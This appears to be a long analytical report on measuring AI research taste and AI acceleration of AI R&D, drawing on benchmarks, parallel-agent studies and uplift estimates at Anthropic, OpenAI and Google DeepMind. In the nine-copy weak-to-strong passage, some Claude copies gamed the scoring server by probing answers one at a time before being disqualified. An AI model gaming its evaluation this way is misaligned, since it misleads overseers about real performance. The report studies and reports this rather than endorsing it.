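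Knowing an experiment's result in advance would save the most GPU time, because nobody would have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. The best models are about halfway in accuracy between a naive forecaster, which repeats the previous score, and a perfect one, which would still make some errors because training is partly random. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap between the two by October 2030, a much slower pace than a doubling every three months.

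### Whether this is research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives every Researcher its problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to pick one, though its name can suggest that it does.

The tasks are also tidier than most research. Each uses one GPU and comes with a fast, reliable score, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to work out what to measure. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could also see the rule when they did the tasks, and they too might have done worse without it. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public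 data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the final score.

The models invented no new methods. An AI judge classified 540 of their final submissions and found that every one adjusted, combined or modified something already published. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either. However, none of the experts' submissions counted as an invention, and only 8% changed the structure of a known method. A well-defined problem with a budget of 40 GPU-hours may not require invention. The result gives no reason to rank people above models at inventing methods, but it doesn't show whether the same would hold on problems that known methods cannot solve.

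The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

Other tests let the AI choose what to study. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models recent research papers and asked for five small follow-up experiments on each. The models predicted the results and ranked their own proposals, and a separate agent tried to run every one. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked proposal was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the proposal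 the model had written down first.

The ranking of models also changes. AI reviewers counted 126 proposals that went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. GPT-6 Astra wrote 42 of them, and Opus 5.5, the leader on TasteVal, wrote 10. The same reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for proposals from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the less obvious ideas were not necessarily the most worth pursuing. Kanke's test has no human baseline, and AI systems did all the judging.

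*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models with people indirectly. Agents read the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions researchers would take than at turning those directions into the specific approaches researchers used. This standard measures agreement with a community, so a good idea that nobody tried in 2026 would count against the agent.

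A more basic objection is that taste may not be a general quantity that one number can describe. *Research is exploration*, a forum comment that predates TasteVal, argues that taste comes from experience with experiments and loses value as a field moves on to problems where old rules of thumb no longer hold. If so, a multiplier of 2.3 on small tasks with one GPU may not apply to the largest training runs, where few people or models have been able to learn which experiments are worth running.

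## Counting parallel copies

In TasteVal, each Researcher, human or AI, worked alone and ran one experiment at a time. A company with its own model isn't limited in this way and can start a thousand copies in an afternoon if it has the chips. How much research this adds depends on what the copies do, though people may say the company has gained a thousand AI researchers.

A thousand copies of a model, like a thousand programmers, can fix about a thousand times as many unrelated bugs as one. If every copy attempts the same problem separately, only one answer is needed, and the other 999 copies just make finding it more likely. A team of copies that divides up a problem falls somewhere in between, depending on how well the problem splits and how much the copies repeat one another's work. Human teams also have to divide problems and avoid repeating work, but a thousand people bring different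 training, habits and opinions, whereas a thousand copies of a model start out the same.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it in 100 attempts and needs 299 attempts to pass 95%. Copies of the agent can work in parallel, so 299 attempts can take little longer than one.

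The formula gives too high a result when p is an average success rate across problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27%. With p = 0.27 and k = 10, the formula gives 96%. Applying it to each problem separately and averaging the results gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and ten attempts at those were hardly better than one.

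In an extreme case, an agent might solve half of all problems 54% of the time and never solve the other half. Its average is also 27%, but no number of copies would solve more than 50% of the problems. A laboratory rarely knows in advance which problems its model can't solve, so the failures look correlated. If nine copies have failed on a problem, the tenth will probably fail too.

Adding a second model has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if they had failed independently.

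### Picking the winner

Even when one copy has the right answer, someone still has to find it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted MATH problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Iyengar found that one of these, taking the most common answer, was right only about 43% of the time. So for more than half of the problems, the model had produced a correct answer that this method did not pick.

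A checker helps, but a small error rate can ruin it. Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied checkers such as unit tests, which are short programs that test other programs and sometimes pass faulty ones. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the laboratory picks at random among the accepted answers. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that its pick is correct approaches

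τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem, a thousand copies will almost certainly produce at least one correct answer. But if the laboratory uses a checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, its pick from the accepted answers will be correct only 32% of the time, because wrong answers are so much more common. Running more copies would not raise that figure. Reaching 90% would require a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

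Better models can make this harder. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Asking more judges is not enough either. When eight AI models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, but added 1.2 to 4.8 points on a set of science questions.

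Splitting a budget into many separate attempts, as agents could in RE-Bench, is therefore most useful when software can check the answers almost perfectly.

### Copies that work as a team

Copies can also divide up a problem, criticise one another's work and share what they find, but communicating uses tokens. If each of n copies reads a message from every other copy, they read n(n − 1) messages in total, or 90 for ten copies and 9,900 for a hundred. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance typically rose at first and then fell. In abstract algebra and formal logic, where redundant or conflicting arguments can disrupt a chain of reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight.

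Teams of identical agents also run out of new ideas quickly. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the variety of research proposals with a score that roughly counts distinct ideas. The score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Adding four agents therefore barely raised the group's total, from about 3.1 distinct ideas to about 3.3.

Variety among agents can matter more than their number. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different underlying models and assigned personas outperformed sixteen identical ones. The most efficient number also depends on how the agents communicate. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) found that this number was one in free-form debate, while the most structured form of communication it studied supported five to ten agents,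 with the higher numbers possible when the agents' errors were less correlated.

These teams were small, and their tasks were mostly short questions or lists of ideas. A research project that takes several days may divide better, because much of it consists of separate experiments.

### The parallelisation exponent

Economists have long faced the same question about people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company that doubles everything in a factory can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper add no more to knowledge than one would.

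The usual way to model this is a growth law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

This is the growth law from the NanoGPT speedrun, with research effort written as E and two additions, a constant θ and an exponent λ. The parallelisation exponent, λ, is the power to which the number of workers is raised to get their joint output. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of workers less than doubles the output. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, as when two researchers make the same improvement to inkjet printers without knowing of each other, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent.

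| Exponent | Output with 50 times the workers | Output with 1,000 times the workers | Workers needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 times | 4 times | 32 times as many |
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 7.9 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 32 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 126 times | 2.7 times as many |
| 1 | 50 times | 1,000 times | Twice as many |

Making researchers 50 times as fast at everything raises their output per calendar year 50-fold whatever the exponent, as long as nothing else is scarce and their experiments speed up as well. They get through 50 years of work in one calendar year, and each of those years builds on the one before. With an exponent of 0.3, having 50 times as many researchers instead would raise output only 3.2-fold.

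Total worker-hours don't distinguish between adding copies and making each copy faster. Two thousand copies at human speed and 200 copies at ten times human speed put in the same number of human-speed hours per day. But if output is proportional to speed and to the number of copies raised to the power 0.5, the 2,000 slower copies produce about 45 times as much as one person, and the 200 faster ones about 141 times as much.

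The evidence on the exponent's value is poor. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. The estimates varied widely, and there was some sign that journals had favoured certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, the measure closest to counting copies.

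Even a precise estimate of duplication among human researchers might not apply to AI. As a field grows, employers may have to hire less able researchers and pay higher salaries, and both can look like duplication in the data. But the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first, and copies can share code and experimental records at once, without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but not to remove the limit.

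The exponent is also unlikely to be the same at every scale. An exponent of 0.4 implies that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is plausible. It also implies that they achieve only as much as one working 16 times as fast, which is much harder to believe. One reason the exponent might fall as numbers grow, suggested in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that a growing workforce may take the easily divided tasks first. The example of 50 times the workers comes from *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about three companies. Its exponents of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 are assumptions rather than measurements.

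Trammell goes further and argues that there is a ceiling on how much extra researchers can add at any given moment. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Trammell says the exponent's AI counterpart has "barely been studied" and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time, to see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

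### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the largest publicly known case, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. They proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says that rumours of a method he developed with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had reached OpenAI. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work.

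| Unit | Navier–Stokes result |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 88 hours, plus 17 to write and check a formal proof |
| Agent-hours | About 880,000 |
| Years of round-the-clock work | About 100 |
| Working years of 2,000 hours | 440 |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion |
| Tokens at public GPT-6 Astra prices | About $6.5 million |

The cost is an estimate because the model was internal and had no public price. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at those prices, and 130 billion is 43% of those tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

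The 440 years is how long the agents ran, expressed in human working years, and not the amount of human work they did. Converting it into human effort would require knowing how long mathematicians need to find the same proof, which nobody knew because the question had been open for about 90 years.

The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is also a rough upper estimate for the group, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run. It doesn't measure how much work the problem required. Nearly 100 agents had earlier settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took up to 176 times as many agent-hours, but OpenAI chose the number of agents, and a group of 1,000 might have succeeded in a week or not at all.

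Adding up the hours also assumes that 10,000 agents achieve 10,000 times as much as one. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.7, they would achieve 631 times as much, and one agent could have matched them in a little over six years. With an exponent of 0.3, one agent could have matched them in 58 days. The figure of 100 years is right only if the exponent is exactly 1 and no agent repeated another's work.

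The agents also worked together, so they were not making 10,000 separate attempts. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent-hour. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After the Euler result, the staff gave that solution to the agents and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass each group's most useful findings to the others. The project also had an unusually good checker, software that can verify a formal proof line by line, so nobody had to read thousands of drafts to pick the winner.

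### Nine copies against two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published a smaller experiment with a human baseline. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the capable model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

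Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies worked for five days, ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and reached 0.97. The table also estimates that the researchers worked eight-hour days at METR's wage of $150 an hour.

| Unit | Two researchers | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Workers at once | 2 | 9 |
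| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Worker-hours | About 112 | 800 |
| Money | About $16,800 in wages, plus experiments | About $18,000, including experiments |
| Experiment compute | No figure | No separate figure |

On these assumptions, the two sides cost about the same. The copies scored four times as high in less time, but they used seven times as many worker-hours. The study gives no score for a single copy working alone, so it cannot show how one copy compares with one human. It also cannot provide a parallelisation exponent, because that would require runs with different numbers of copies.

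The copies had some advantages over the researchers. They had the researchers' code for the baseline methods, so they started from the human result, and their success depended partly on the researchers' week of work. They were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning known ones. The copies could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some abused this, for example by changing one answer at a time to find out which were correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

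Tests on new data give a better idea of how well the 0.97 result generalizes. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also says the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score.

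In an August follow-up on ten other alignment failures, Anthropic compared automated Claude researchers with 28 human safety researchers. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance and the humans closed 20%. But the humans had at most eight hours, while the automated researchers could improve their methods through repeated testing, so the comparison does not hold time fixed.

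### Whether copies can replace a varied field

Many copies of an AI could do worse than a group of human researchers even if the AI matches each of them individually, because a field also benefits from differences among its members. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, since Bohr would have doubted different things than Einstein did.

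The loss can be large when copies pool their judgement. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of k copies is only as accurate as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and a million copies are worth hardly any more.

One reply is that variety is easy to add. Wen and colleagues also ran nine copies without giving each a different starting direction. The copies soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the model train on its own predictions, and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Giving each copy a vague hint, such as to look inside the model or to reweight the data, was enough to prevent this convergence, but the hints came from outside the copies. When the researchers had Claude write a large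 pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas again clustered around a few directions, and results were much worse.

Another reply, from Anthropic, is that volume may make up for judgement. If experiments are cheap, copies can try enough ideas to find what a more perceptive researcher would have seen at once. The argument is most convincing where experiments are small and scoring is automatic, as in the nine-copy study. Volume does not help if every copy overlooks the same idea, or if each test needs a training run that costs millions of dollars.

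Human fields are also less varied than the objection implies. Researchers follow fashions and race for the same results, which is part of why economists find exponents below 1. A laboratory that wants a thousand more people also has to hire from a limited pool. Many copies of one excellent researcher might therefore outperform a more varied but weaker group, at least until the copies began to repeat one another's work.

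Trammell expects the shortage of variety to be temporary, because developers can retrain neural networks far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Today's models may not differ enough to provide that variety. Iyengar looked at 175 AI systems that various developers had submitted to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found 26 problems that none of the systems had solved. Some of the 26 may have faulty tests, but the rest show weaknesses that all the systems shared.

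## From faster tasks to faster research

At AI companies, people and AI systems now do much of the research together. A researcher may direct several agents at once, check their results and decide what to try next, so nobody can separate the AI's output from the person's. A company can still ask how much more its researchers achieve with AI than they would without it. Figures for Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 times to 12 times, partly because they measure different things:

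- **Task speed-up** is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.
- **Output volume** is a count of what people produce, such as lines of code or experiments per person.
- **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's working time, across the whole job.
- **Research speed-up** is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of progress, which depends on compute as well as labour.

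A task can speed up far more than the research it belongs to, as an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the task speed-up was enormous. But Anthropic describes this as work nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes therefore added to output without saving anyone four years, and they sped up research only to the extent that the errors had been slowing it down.

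Researcher uplift is the hardest of the four to define. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defines a company's serial uplift as X if it would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have all its staff work X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel uplift is defined the same way, but with X times as many staff instead of faster staff, and it is worth less for the same X. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, a serial uplift of 3 is worth as much as a parallel uplift of 9. The uplift figures below are serial.

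### How eight times the code becomes 1.8 times the pace

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per person per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

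In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure might nevertheless imply about research. Kwa divided a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and combined the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, q_n is the quantity of code, q_o is the quantity of other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If the other work stays the same, a 1% increase in code raises research output by about β%, and multiplying the quantity of code by M multiplies research output by M^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. With M = 8, the researcher uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83.

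To account for compute, Greenblatt suggests a second Cobb-Douglas function, in which progress in algorithms depends on labour with a weight of 0.55 and on experiment compute with a weight of 0.45. If AI makes labour 2.83 times as effective and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

AI also progresses because companies train models with more compute, and better algorithms do not speed up that growth in compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. On that split, overall AI progress would be (2/3 × 1.77) + 1/3 = 1.51 times as fast.

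| Quantity | Figure | Why it differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 | |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | Coding is only half the job |
| Speed-up of research on algorithms | 1.8 | Experiments still need the same chips |
| Speed-up of AI progress as a whole | 1.5 | Training runs grow no faster than before |

All four figures can be true of one company in the same month. An Anthropic manager could report eight times as much code as before, while a researcher feels nearly three times as productive and an outside evaluator sees progress at less than twice the old pace.

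The pace can also rise for reasons other than AI's help. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's weights multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If a company had eight times the compute in two years and a researcher uplift of 3.52, its research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI's help would account for only a factor of 2.

Both exponents are rough estimates. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the same eightfold increase would imply an uplift of 1.9, and if they had spent 70%, it would imply 4.3. Greenblatt also finds labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would turn an uplift of 2.83 into a research speed-up of 1.4 or 2.1.

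### Whether more code can make up for less thinking

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that code can partly replace other work, but only to a certain degree. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [β·q_n^ρ + (1 − β)·q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. When σ is near zero, more of one is of little use without more of the other, and when σ is large, the two are close substitutes. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

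Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, the uplift U and the increase in code M are

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g, so Kwa used the second equation to find g. When σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = g²/U. Together they give g² = 4g + 4, so g is about 4.8 and U about 2.9.

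| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, because researchers shift how they spend their time. If code is a good substitute for other work, they code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. If it is a poor substitute, they spend the hours AI frees on other work, so only a huge speed-up could have produced eight times the code. The two effects cancel almost perfectly partly by luck, because the cancellation is strongest when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

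The result varies much more with σ if the calculation starts from the speed-up on coding tasks. If a company knew only that AI made coding eight times as fast, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to start from output volume rather than task speed-up, although volume is a good guide only if people spend their time where it is most useful.

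### Wordier code and code that hardly matters

The most direct objection is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's best evidence came from a METR trial in early 2025. The ten developers who worked both with and without AI added more lines when they could use it, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code after adjusting for the extra lines.

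Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. Still, researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, so it could grow longer without anyone noticing.

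AI may also help most with the least important code. Kwa divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. That lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much time researchers used to spend on each kind.

A related problem is code that nobody would have written by hand. People at METR now have AI diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo its entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. This code has some value, but probably much less than the code researchers would have written without AI. Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, thought the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. In that case, Anthropic would have only about 2.5 times as much useful code.

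| Assumption | Increase in code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code is equally valuable | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 8 | 2.3–2.7 | 1.6–1.7 |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Rush's suggestion, in the simple formula | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Other considerations raise the estimate. Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing everything, Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and others at METR disagreed. Rush mainly objected that no single metric can support so large a change of view.

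Staff's own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Greenblatt put the serial uplift at about 1.55 and thought 4 very unlikely. Part of this gap may come from the survey question, since producing four times as much on one's current projects differs from working four times as fast at everything.

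### The trial in which developers felt faster

The early-2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust such impressions. METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Developers who worked both with and without AI also wrote more code when they used it.

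The slowdown applies to the models of that time. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer models, it found signs of a speed-up but could no longer measure its size reliably. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low.

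METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer would need three hours for each of four tasks without agents, but finishes all four in four hours by having agents work on them at the same time. The developer has done twelve hours' work in four, but a study that timed each task separately would record a slowdown, because each task took an hour longer from start to finish.

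METR has since relied partly on surveys. Its May 2026 survey asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of their work. According to Kwa, METR's participants reported an average uplift of around 2. Asking about value helps with the problem of barely useful code, but people may still misjudge their own productivity.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

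OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from the company's November report. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. The rate also depended on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

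How much an agent speeds up a task depends on its success rate and on the time a person spends instructing it, checking its work and redoing the task when it fails. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes, and that the person does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes the person 2.56 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.2. At 46%, it takes 1.87 hours, a speed-up of 1.6. Doubling the success rate therefore raises the speed-up by about a third. The gain for the whole job would be smaller, because researchers do not hand all their work to agents.

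OpenAI also reports that the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' spending at up to $23,000 a day. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a junior researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's AI use costs as much at list prices as two junior researchers. But this is a measure of input, and the researcher does not necessarily gain the output of two colleagues.

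In September, OpenAI had already warned that the overall pace of research "likely won't keep pace with" its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It still thought that agents were speeding up progress meaningfully.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

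These findings are compatible. A company can have AI write most of its code and see no change in pace if writing code was not the bottleneck, or if the effect is too small to show up in a noisy index. But Google DeepMind's account has since become less clear. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, named recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or models, and the company has published no figure that would settle the matter.

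### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR first looked at how fast the models were improving and then asked how much of the change came from AI, rather than working up from code to research.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also published a broader range of 1.3 to 3, which is its judgement of what would not surprise it. Mowshowitz (2026) mislabels this range as a statistical interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI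 in 2027*.

The estimate depends on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged trend. Adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

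On an index, "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year, which assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is uncertain how far it applies to wider abilities. AP (2026) reported, without any such limit, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

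If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Kwa's comparable figure is 1.5, which comes from code written some months before the assessment ended. Kwa's higher figure of 1.77 isn't comparable because it covers only research on algorithms, while the index also reflects training compute.

Outsiders have little information with which to check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that they could help competitors. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though it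 used free tokens from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company.

### Who or what deserves the credit

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments may have contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait for testing. Allowing for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

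Greenblatt's weights show why the effect could be so large. If effective labour and experiment compute both rose 2.5-fold, research on algorithms would go 2.5 times as fast. The rise in effective labour alone would make it 1.66 times as fast, accounting for 0.66 of the increase of 1.5, or 44%. However, Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic's actual spending on experiments may have grown more slowly. How to assign credit is also in dispute, since someone could fairly count the chips' effect as an indirect result of AI if Anthropic bought them only because AI had made them more useful.

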